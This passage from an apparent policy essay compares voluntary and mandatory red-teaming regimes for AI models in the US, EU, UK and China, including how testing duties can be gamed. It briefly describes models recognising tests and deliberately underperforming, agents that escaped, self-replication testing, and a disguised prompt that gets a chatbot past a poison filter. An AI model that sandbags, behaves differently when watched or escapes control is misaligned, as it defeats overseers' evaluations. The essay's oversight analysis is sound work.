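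Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors in other industries handle trade secrets safely, for instance by working on the company's premises or on secured computers. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary the auditor had confirmed was fair. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditor's judgment, which is easier if someone competent inspects the auditors.

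Better access may not be enough if a model can tell when it is being tested. It might behave well during the test but differently in use, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Making a test compulsory does not solve this problem, and a standardized test might be easier for a model to recognize.

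The defenders would have auditors look beyond the model's replies. At level 2, auditors would use the model's internal workings to search for deliberate underperformance, and would check that the version they tested is the one in use. They would also make tests resemble real use and, at higher levels, keep monitoring the model after release. These steps should make deception harder, but Brundage and colleagues don't claim that current methods can rule it out.

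Cotra has a more basic doubt about audits, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. She thinks companies' claims about this risk are too general to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. An auditor could check every claim a company had made and learn little about whether its models were safe. She wants common standards for the whole industry, but thinks researchers must first produce much better evidence.

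She would therefore have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, look for evidence inside the companies, and publish as much of it as they can. Scientists elsewhere could then judge the investigators as well as the companies, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. A legal duty based on this approach would guarantee investigators the right to ask their own questions and publish the evidence, even when the company would prefer a simple certificate.

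## The case for keeping testing voluntary

Anthropic chose to give METR access to its private files, and the British and American government institutes tested models whose developers had also volunteered. Supporters of voluntary testing can cite both cases as evidence that cooperation works. They can also argue that compulsion would undermine some of this cooperation. A company that wants outside help may show testers whatever seems useful, but if the law required testing, it might show them only what it had to and have its lawyers read the report first.

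### Whether testers write more frankly without a mandate

Blunt red-team reports are the most useful to engineers. The toxicologist in the invented example might write that the chatbot gave her a dangerous answer fourteen times out of twenty, that a poisoner could use it, and that an engineer had raised the same problem in March. If a regulator could fine the developer because of what she wrote, the company's lawyers would want it changed. They might ask her to leave out the engineer's earlier warning, or to give her opinion of the danger by phone. The final report would contain no false statements, but the engineers would learn less from it.

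The same worry led security researchers to warn in 2000 that red teaming "is not an audit", a warning Feffer and colleagues cite. Treating a test as an audit can weaken it before the testers write anything, because staff who expect an audit try to show that their system is sound, when a red team needs them to admit where they would attack it. If an engineer doubts the chatbot's new filter but keeps quiet, the toxicologist may spend her two weeks testing something else.

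As Feffer and colleagues present it, the claim is a warning from experienced people, not a measurement. Their own study used public accounts and research papers, which can't show what an engineer decided not to mention. The incentive to leave things out is plausible, but its size is unknown, and it matters a great deal whether a mandate would make a report lose one awkward sentence or most of its value.

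Voluntary testing doesn't remove the legal risk either. If a customer poisons somebody and the family sues, a court may order the developer to hand over the toxicologist's report, whether or not a statute required her to write it. So testers probably already do some of the guarded writing that people fear a mandate would cause. Employers can also discourage candor on their own, as the Chinese tester's managers apparently did when they ordered his team to stop attacking.

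The EU's first months of enforcement provide limited and mixed evidence. The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about their escaped agents were insufficient. The companies may have shared all they were willing to share voluntarily, or they may already have been guarded because fines were now possible. But Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its staff found in August 2026, the month the Commission gained its power to fine. One public disclosure is little evidence of what employees put in their internal notes.

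A law can also punish a lack of candor, as the EU does when it fines companies for giving regulators misleading information. But such a fine doesn't recover what a tester never wrote down.

### Room to try different methods

When a law lists dangers, a company that wants to limit its legal risk will test for those dangers and may test for nothing else. A developer that tested only for the EU's systemic risks might never hire a toxicologist to ask its model about household poisons. A developer with no legal duty to test could choose its targets based on customers' complaints or its engineers' fears.

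Voluntary testing has produced a variety of methods, as the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined show. Critics blame this variety on the vagueness of the term "red-teaming", but it is equally consistent with a field that was still finding out what works. If so, a law that fixed one method in 2023 might have picked a poor one.

But experiments help other companies only if the results are published in useful detail, and companies often don't do that. A company can also use its freedom to test less, as Thomas says OpenAI did. The argument from experimentation is strongest for companies that already test seriously, and it gives no reason to expect more from the others.

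### Methods that change faster than laws

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and could first fine a developer for poor testing in August 2026. If the Act had listed the attacks that testers must try, the list would have been two years old by then, as old as the stock prompts that made the two engineers' afternoon of testing nearly worthless. Attackers and defenders change their methods within months, and amending a statute to keep up can take years.

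The AI Act does not name particular methods and leaves the detail to a Code that is easier to revise. The argument from speed therefore counts more against laws that do name methods than against legal duties in general.

Numerical thresholds also become outdated. Both the AI Act and the 2023 executive order selected models by the amount of computation used to train them, but developers keep learning to get more capability from the same amount. Officials can avoid this problem by measuring what a model can do and moving the threshold as models improve. President Trump adopted this approach in a June 2026 order that made participation voluntary.

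### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, is the main current American example of voluntary testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the scheme. They were to build a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at advanced cyber tasks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

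The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners." That release may come well before the public gets the model. The developer can help choose the partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The government must protect the developer's secrets, and officials may not treat this part of the order as authority to create a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models.

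In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the agencies met their deadline. By August 4 the framework was complete and talks about the next steps had begun. This supports the argument from speed, because NIST's guidance under the 2023 order was still a draft after almost 15 months.

The scheme also avoids one kind of checkbox compliance. Government staff examine the model themselves, so a developer gains nothing by submitting a polished memo. Developers also can't easily train a model to do well on a test they have never seen.

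However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the classified threshold may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. Outsiders also can't judge whether the benchmark is any good.

The scheme is also much narrower than red teaming. The order concerns cyberattacks, so it wouldn't cover the school nurse's request for poison recipes. It doesn't mention red teaming, call for developers to run their own tests, or require them to fix or publish anything. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the government to draw on CAISI, whose separate voluntary agreements with major developers also cover biological and chemical dangers.

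Trump had called off the signing of an earlier draft in May, officially because he worried that it might become a "blocker" to innovation. Lawyers disagree about what he changed. The law firm Steptoe writes that the earlier draft reportedly made a 90-day review mandatory, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine found that the only substantive change was cutting the review from 90 days to 30. The second account fits better with *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), which calls the two versions "nearly identical".

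### When a company would rather not cooperate

The day after the signing, Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported critics' warnings that the order offered "performative reassurances" and would change little about how and when companies deploy models. The article also reported that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting program, had gutted the government's security teams. The framework did not yet exist, so the critics' warnings were predictions, but the text of the order gives good grounds for them.

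A developer can decline to participate, even after asking the government whether its model is covered and learning that it is. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports that unanswered questions about what companies gain and give up raise doubts about whether the scheme will work. Steptoe suggests that participants may face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to the government more quickly, but the order guarantees neither benefit.

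A developer can take part while doing very little. The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, so two days of access would fit its wording. It also doesn't specify whether officials get the final version of the model, or a version without the safety filter. The framework could settle these points, but a company that disliked the terms could leave. The invented developer might give the government two days with an early version of its chatbot and then tell customers that it works with federal security agencies on safety. The public would get about as much reassurance as from a checkbox test under a mandate, and no regulator could demand more.

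Voluntary schemes may also be less voluntary than they look. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. The suspension of Fable 5 came ten days after Trump signed the order. A developer that knows the government can do this may cooperate out of fear. It would then have much of the legal exposure that voluntary testing is supposed to avoid, without a law that sets out what it must do.

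On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). If companies keep their promises partly to avoid such a law, the threat of a law deserves some of the credit.

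Even a willing company can't always keep cooperating. In September 2026 the White House ordered American developers to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos 5.1. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarizes newspaper reports that the administration reversed the order in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The British testers had no legal right to access the models.

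### The British government's reason

The UK has relied on voluntary access to models since it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. On December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for a change at the Doha Forum. She said developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and that such evaluation should become as normal as safety assessment in aviation and medicine. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, appeared on BBC television the next day and rejected a law requiring this.

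Reynolds's objection to compulsory testing was that Britain might lose the use of foreign technology, not that the tests would be worse. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he called mandatory independent checks "counter-productive". *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a longer and more conditional quotation, in which a legal step would be counterproductive if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He said the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, so this was "not something any one country could pass a law for". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away.

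His position is a judgment about bargaining power, so it does not support the arguments from candor, experimentation or speed. The European experience counts partly against it. The EU has had a testing duty since August 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its Code instead of leaving the market. Britain is a much smaller market, however, so a developer might be more willing to delay a release there. The White House's September order also showed how easily Britain can lose access to American models, although Britain had not passed a testing law.

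The government has not permanently ruled out making testing compulsory. Narayan said in August that he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if needed, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Ministers could, without contradiction, want the power to test a model that worries them and oppose a rule that every model needs an independent test before release.

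The MP Anneliese Dodds has asked whether the voluntary approach needs a review. According to Westminster Brief, she objected that the institute's analysis of models before release did not prevent the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. A duty to test might not have prevented them either, unless it came with a duty to act on the results.

A law would also need people to enforce it. Narayan (2026), in the October 12 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalled that Britain's early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, which began with only four inspectors. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts and, by Metreweli's figures, £80 million a year, compared with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion.

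## Whether good red teaming can be written into a rule

Even with enough inspectors, a regulator can enforce a testing law only if the wording lets it tell good testing from bad. Supporters and critics of mandates first disagree about whether any wording can do that. If a law requires only "adequate" red teaming, the regulator may have to accept weak tests. If it lists the steps a company must take, the company can take those steps and stop, even when its testers know a better attack. Supporters have to believe that careful drafting and a competent regulator can keep both problems small. Skeptics can answer that when a rule is clear enough for a company to be sure of meeting it, the company can probably find a way to meet it with little effort.

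### Two programs that could make the same claim

Two very different testing programs could both truthfully report "internal and external red-teaming", the phrase in the White House commitments, if each used both company staff and outsiders. In program A, testers with no special expertise might make 500 attempts to get a dangerous answer from a model through its public chat window. In program B, a team that includes specialists in biology and computer security might make 50,000 attempts on a version of the same model with the safeguards removed.

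Suppose the model has a flaw that appears, on average, once in 10,000 attempts. If p is the chance that one attempt reveals the flaw and n is the number of attempts, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. That is about 95 percent for A's 500 attempts and about 0.7 percent for B's 50,000. A would very probably report, truthfully, that it had found nothing. But if customers then made a million similar attempts, they would get about 100 dangerous answers.

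By the same formula, testers need roughly 3 ÷ p attempts (30,000 in this case) to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a flaw at least once. A clean result from A is therefore good evidence only against flaws that appear more often than about once in 170 attempts, and a clean result from B only against those that appear more often than about once in 17,000.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that testers recognize the flaw when they see it, and that the flaw appears equally often in both versions of the model. None of these assumptions fully holds in real testing. If B's attempts were light rewordings of 200 prompts, they might reveal little more than 200 separate tests would.

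The testers' skill also changes p. If A's testers were as inventive as the toxicologist and each attempt had a 1 in 200 chance of revealing the flaw, 500 attempts would miss it only about 8 percent of the time. If B's testers sent blunt requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it, 50,000 attempts would miss it 95 percent of the time. B also could not discover that the school nurse's story gets past the filter, because B's version of the model has no filter.

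### Which wording would tell A from B

A drafter who wanted to accept B and reject A could write a rule about effort, access, coverage, testers, reporting or outcome. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Rule about | Example | Would A satisfy it? | The least a company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Make at least 50,000 attempts | No | Have a program reword 200 old prompts 250 times each |
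| Access | Include a version without safeguards | No | Open that version to testers for one afternoon |
| Coverage | Test for each of 20 listed dangers | Yes, with 25 attempts on each | Ask a few blunt questions about each danger |
| Testers | Include a specialist in each danger | No | Hire specialists for a day and hand them a script |
| Reporting | State the attempts, access, expertise and results | Yes, but the report would show how little A did | Run a weak test and describe it accurately |
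| Outcome | Release the model only if testing produces no dangerous answer | Yes, about 95 percent of the time | Test as little as possible |

The outcome rule would reward the wrong program, even though it sounds the strictest. B would find the flaw about five times on average and fail, while A would usually pass. An outcome rule makes sense only if someone other than the company chooses the test, or if the rule also controls how hard the company must look.

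The rules about access and testers would separate A from B and be easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a specialist took part or an unfiltered version was available. A law could combine several of these rules, which would make the cheapest compliant program noticeably better than A. But a bored specialist with full access and a quota of attempts could still satisfy the rules about effort, access, coverage and testers. The reporting rule leaves the method open and gives the regulator the facts, but it improves testing only if somebody reads the reports and can object to a poor one.

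### Europe's choice of reports over indicators

Early drafts of the EU's Code of Practice contained key performance indicators, which were meant to give companies and the AI Office measurable signs of compliance. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) removed them in March 2025 and states that companies should not expect any in the final version. It instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments".

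Their drafting principles may explain why. They wanted each measure to be specific enough for a company to know how to meet it, but hard to circumvent. They wrote that one way to do this was to avoid unnecessary proxies, which are easy to count but only stand in for the real goal. The number of attempts is such a proxy, as the rewording program in the table shows. Oliver and colleagues also wanted the Code to refer to sources that change over time, such as incident databases and technical standards, so that the expected level of testing could rise without rewriting the Code. A company that could show equal or better safety by a less burdensome method would get credit for it.

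Under this approach, a company running program A would have to tell the AI Office how it had tested the model. The company could do the minimum by accurately reporting its 500 attempts and arguing that they were enough for a fairly weak model. The office could reject that argument, but it would have to explain why. An indicator of 50,000 attempts would have made that explanation unnecessary. Dropping the indicators made the rule harder to game, but it also made violations harder to prove.

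### China's question banks and pass rates

China took the more precise approach in its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard mainly covers generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, and it supports official work such as registering and evaluating them.

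The main text requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. An appendix "for reference" describes how to measure this:

- **Question bank:** The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. The bank has at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14.
- **Safety of answers:** People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Keyword filters or classification software check the answers to another sample of at least 1,000. The model must reach 90 percent in both checks.
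- **Refusals:** The company builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and at most 5 percent of the second.

With these numbers, two inspectors who use the same questions should get similar results, and a company can tell in advance roughly whether it will pass. The limit on unnecessary refusals means that a chatbot that refused everything would fail. The monthly updates should keep a company from using the same prompts for two years, as the engineers in the invented example did.

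But the test measures how a model usually behaves, and red teamers often look for rare failures. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, a flaw that appears once in 10,000 attempts would not show up in 1,000 questions about 90 percent of the time. Even if it did show up, the model could still pass, because the test allows up to 100 unsafe answers.

A model can also fail every question on one subject and still have a high overall pass rate. The school nurse's request fits best under endangering another person's health, one of the 14 risks that need only 20 questions each. Failing all 20 would lower a model's pass rate on a bank of 2,000 questions by only one percentage point. The bank of questions the model should refuse doesn't have to cover that risk.

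A company doing the minimum could fill its question bank with blunt questions, train the model to handle them and then test it on a sample of the same questions. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model, and its sections on training and testing don't tell companies to keep those questions separate from the ones used to measure the pass rate. Training on known failures is good practice, and the toxicologist's employer did it too, but a model's score on questions it was trained on is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. Officials or outside evaluators could avoid this problem by using their own private question bank.

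A precise list also directs testing toward the risks that worry its authors. The first group of risks in the Standardization Administration of China's list concerns "socialist core values" and includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The list does not name biological weapons or cyberattacks as separate risks, though both are central to the EU's Code. Even clear numerical requirements may be hard to enforce. The introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation of the standard, expresses doubt about how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

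### A form for reporting red teaming

A law could require answers to detailed questions about testing without setting numerical targets. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions for the people who run a red-team exercise, whereas China's question bank consists of prompts for the model. They intended theirs as a guide to future exercises, but a regulator could turn it into a reporting form.

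Before the exercise, the organizers state which version of the model they will test, what safeguards it has, which danger they are looking for, and why they chose that danger. They also set the level of risk they will accept and explain how they will judge whether the exercise succeeded. They describe who is on the team, each member's expertise and incentives, and what the team might overlook.

During the exercise, the organizers record the instructions, methods, automated tools, time, computing power and access to the model. They consider whether these resources match those of a real attacker. Afterward, they report what the exercise cost, what they found, who may see the results and why they withheld any details. They name the person responsible for each fix and explain how they will check that the fix works.

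A and B would look very different on this form. A would look especially weak in the comparison with a real attacker, since a determined criminal could easily make more than 500 attempts. Setting the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after finding a problem, that it was never important.

A company could do the minimum by answering every question vaguely. It might write that the team had "relevant expertise" and "no known blind spots", and that it would address any findings "as appropriate". A regulator could prevent some of this by asking for numbers and names where possible and returning incomplete forms. But it could not easily tell whether a company had chosen an unimportant danger because it honestly misjudged the risk or because it expected a clean result. Feffer and colleagues want further work to improve and evaluate the question bank, so its value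 as a legal form is untested.

To make results easier to compare, CSET suggests measuring edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. If a tester can get past an old filter by changing three words of a forbidden request, but must rewrite the whole request to get past a new one, the new filter may be stronger. The measure has a weakness as a legal target, because a prompt can be very different from the original and still be easy to write, for example if a program adds a page of nonsense to it.

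Comparing guarded and unguarded versions can also mislead. An unguarded chatbot might answer nearly all of the engineers' 200 stock prompts while the guarded one refused 194. Those results would make the safeguards look excellent, though a simply disguised request could still get past them.

CSET also suggests that red teamers examine a whole product, including the search engine or other services connected to the model, because some failures appear only when the parts interact. It suggests that companies repeat the exercise regularly and first release a model to a small group of users, whose behavior would give red teamers new ideas. Under another of its proposals, a body such as NIST would publish a list of best practices. If a law required companies to follow the list, a company could do the minimum by following each item mechanically, so the list would need frequent revision.

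CSET also raises the possibility of making companies liable for harm their models cause. Regulators would then not have to prescribe a test, because a company that expected to pay for poisonings would have its own reason to hire a toxicologist. But courts would struggle to value many of the harms, and liability would not necessarily make companies disclose how they test. A company might also change nothing if it thought victims were unlikely to win in court.

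### Loose duties to test, strict duties to report

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, place requirements on a scale from vague principles, such as driving at a reasonable speed, to precise rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour. Rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and leave companies free to find better methods, but a regulator has to judge each case, and a company may do too little or more than it needs to.

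They recommend choosing a point on this scale separately for each duty. The choice depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know what would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. If the duty needs more detail, a legislature, a regulator or a standards body could supply it. The best choice among them depends on which has the knowledge, can update the text quickly, and has the right incentives.

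Schuett and colleagues concluded that requirements for red teaming should be "rather abstract for now". When they published this advice in July 2024, the field had no best practices, the best way to draw out a model's abilities varied from model to model, and developers usually knew the most about their own models. A law could therefore require "adequate" testing and perhaps name red teaming, the abilities to test for, and a role for outsiders. They would not have gone much further even in a voluntary standard.

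They thought reporting duties could already be "quite specific", because governments knew roughly what information they needed and companies had commercial reasons to withhold it. Under this combination, both A and B could claim to be adequate, but one would report 500 attempts and the other 50,000.

The regulator would then have to decide whether 500 was enough, so Schuett and colleagues make close oversight part of the proposal. Regulators would get access to company information, power to correct poor practices, and help from outside evaluators. Some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Without that oversight, a company doing the minimum could run program A, call it adequate and hear no objection. People who later scored companies against the White House commitments disagreed about how to apply the wording, and a regulator would face the same difficulty with "adequate".

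The proposal relies heavily on the assumption that regulators can judge a company's methods better than they can prescribe them. This is plausible when a company takes a crude shortcut, such as testing with stale prompts, but less so when qualified people do half-hearted work. An official who rejects a test must give reasons, and other companies will soon treat those reasons as the rule. Schuett and colleagues would probably welcome that, since they expect regulation to become more precise as best practices emerge and officials gain expertise.

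American nuclear regulation moved in the other direction, from detailed requirements toward broader principles. The industry found the early requirements burdensome, and they did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. The regulator began shifting toward principles in the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues point out that the government developed nuclear technology first and so began with more expertise than industry, whereas in AI, companies have most of the expertise.

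They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, which they admit could support either approach. A company that reads "adequate" as loosely as possible would probably look for gaps in a precise rule too. They accept that more detailed rules may be better if their assumptions prove wrong.

The EU's Code, like their advice, emphasizes reporting. But this is not independent support for the advice, because Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups.

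### Regulating how a company manages risk

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) proposes management-based regulation, in which the law regulates how a company manages risk but leaves most of its methods open. A company would have to identify what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it, follow them, check the results and revise the plan. The law could require red teaming, among other practices, as part of this cycle.

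Their main reason is that AI systems vary too much and change too quickly for officials to write one set of technical rules for all of them. They compare such rules to guardrails on a road whose route nobody knows in advance. A rule that works like a leash would leave developers room to explore, but it would protect other people only while somebody supervises the developers.

Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her correctly. They suggest that a regulator or outside auditor reviewing the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. Someone examining that particular car could have thought of darkness, which a general rule about testing might never have mentioned.

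Under this approach, an inspector can check the company's own written commitments, which are more definite than the word "adequate". But the company can easily commit to very little. Its plan could call for 500 attempts through the public chat window before each release, with an annual review. If the company followed that plan, an auditor who checked only whether practice matched the plan would approve program A.

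Coglianese and Crum warn that, without audits and continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions" in this way. They would allow stricter duties for riskier systems or those with a record of problems. The law could require more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or a regulator's approval of the plan itself. A regulator with the power to approve plans could reject the 500-attempt plan before testing began.

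In support, they cite research that linked planning requirements to lower toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses, though they add that such requirements never guarantee good results. The comparison with AI has a weakness, because officials can measure pollution or count cases of food poisoning regardless of a company's plan. With a chatbot, they may learn that the plan was poor only after somebody finds a flaw the company's testers missed.

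Coglianese and Crum think a precise rule could work for a danger that people already understand. They suggest that a law might require chatbots to respond to requests for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis hotline. A similar rule could forbid chatbots from explaining how to make a poisonous gas from household products. An inspector could then test the chatbot directly with the nurse's story, the novelist's and a few new ones, without relying on the developer's paperwork.

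## What AI companies did under the commitments and the newer laws

A developer could have kept its 2023 promise to the White House with two days of shallow red teaming. Some signatories plainly did more, while others published so little that outsiders can't tell what they did. The EU and three American states have since written similar promises into law. So far, the laws have visibly changed what companies write down and what investigators can learn from them, but there is much less evidence about whether companies test any better.

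### Sixteen companies scored on what they had published

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what each company had published about its own conduct by December 31, 2024. This included research papers, blog posts and the technical summaries known as model cards, but not leaks or press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

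Two of the researchers scored every item separately, each citing a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. This was clearly better than chance, since about half of the final scores were "yes" and two people guessing at random would have agreed roughly half the time. But a company's score could still have depended a good deal on who read its documents.

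On average, companies satisfied 52 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13 percent. Many companies received full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. If that commitment were excluded, the average would fall to about 46 percent.

The 16 companies did worse on red teaming than on the commitments as a whole, earning only 17 of 48 possible points, or 35 percent. All of them had described what their models could do, which also helps market the models, but only two received credit for red teaming that covered every risk on the White House list.

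| Companies, with overall score | Internal red teaming | External red teaming | Every listed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (77%), Meta (67%), Nvidia (50%) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft (73%), Amazon (67%) | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere (43%), Scale AI (37%), Stability AI (37%) | No | Yes | No |
| IBM (53%), Salesforce (47%), Adobe (37%), Inflection (37%), Palantir (37%), Apple (13%) | No | No | No |

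A "no" means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. IBM scored slightly above the overall average without any credit for red teaming.

Some of the scores depended on fine distinctions. Adobe had described internal red teaming of its image generator, Firefly, but received no credit because it was unclear which dangers the testers had looked for. Adobe also paid outsiders who reported flaws, but the researchers did not count this as an organized program of external red teaming. Amazon lost the point for coverage because there was no evidence that it had tested whether its models could copy themselves or what happened when they used other tools.

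Anthropic received the coverage point for tests in national security, weapons, and trust and safety. That entry doesn't mention self-replication, although another lists results Anthropic published on it. The Amazon entries are harder to reconcile, since one records no evidence of external red teaming and another records that Amazon reported using it but didn't publish the results. The finding that only two companies covered every risk is therefore less firm than it looks in the table, though changing a point or two would not alter the overall pattern.

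### Disclosure, test quality and cause

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have tested its models thoroughly and still scored zero, because the commitments required public reports on safety but not proof that each promise had been kept. They also point out that some commitments make little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a company broke a promise.

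The scoring can also give companies too much credit, which matters more for checkbox compliance. The indicator for external red teaming has only two values, so a company could earn the same point for a few days' work as for several months'. OpenAI received all three red-teaming points. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The scores may be based on a later OpenAI model, but the scoring method would not have penalized the rush.

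Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly. He was judging companies by what the wording allowed, while Wang and colleagues, who reported an average score of 52 percent, required public proof. As his best example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all rewarded people who reported flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The wording allowed that exclusion. He also found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, which the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, which it considered a possible precursor to self-replication.

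The scores can't show that the commitments caused the companies' conduct. Wang and colleagues gave credit for some documents that companies had published before they signed, but didn't score that earlier period separately, and they had no group of non-signatories for comparison. Some of the testing would probably have happened anyway, since OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before the White House asked for commitments. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 42.5 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the commitments suited the first group's business better. They recommend that future signatories report what they changed because of a commitment, which would give others a claim to check.

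### Three state laws built on companies' own plans

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that rely on safety frameworks, the plans that companies publish for assessing and limiting severe risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

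California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as in the 2023 executive order. Such a company must publish a framework and follow it. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of any material change, according to National Law Review. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

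The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and according to National Law Review, private citizens cannot sue under the law. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The EU's maximum penalty is at least 3 percent of annual revenue.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold for covered companies at $100 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version dropped the audits and raised the threshold "to address opposition concerns".

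New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day with similar duties. Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require an annual independent audit of each large developer, a requirement that starts in 2028.

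### Writing a plan that is easy to keep

SB 53 lets the company choose its tests. Suppose the invented developer has grown past both of California's thresholds and its lawyers are drafting its red-teaming commitments. One draft promises that two outside specialists in each type of danger will attack the release version for ten working days. Another reads, "Before release, qualified staff will conduct adversarial testing appropriate to the model's risks."

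The first draft describes much better testing, but it gives the attorney general a promise to enforce. If one specialist falls ill on the eighth day and the company releases the model anyway, it has broken its own plan. Under the second draft, the two engineers could spend their usual afternoon on 200 stock prompts, and the attorney general would have to prove that they were unqualified or that the testing was inappropriate. A law that punishes only broken promises gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Customers, investors and rival developers may give it a reason to promise more if they read the frameworks and notice vague ones.

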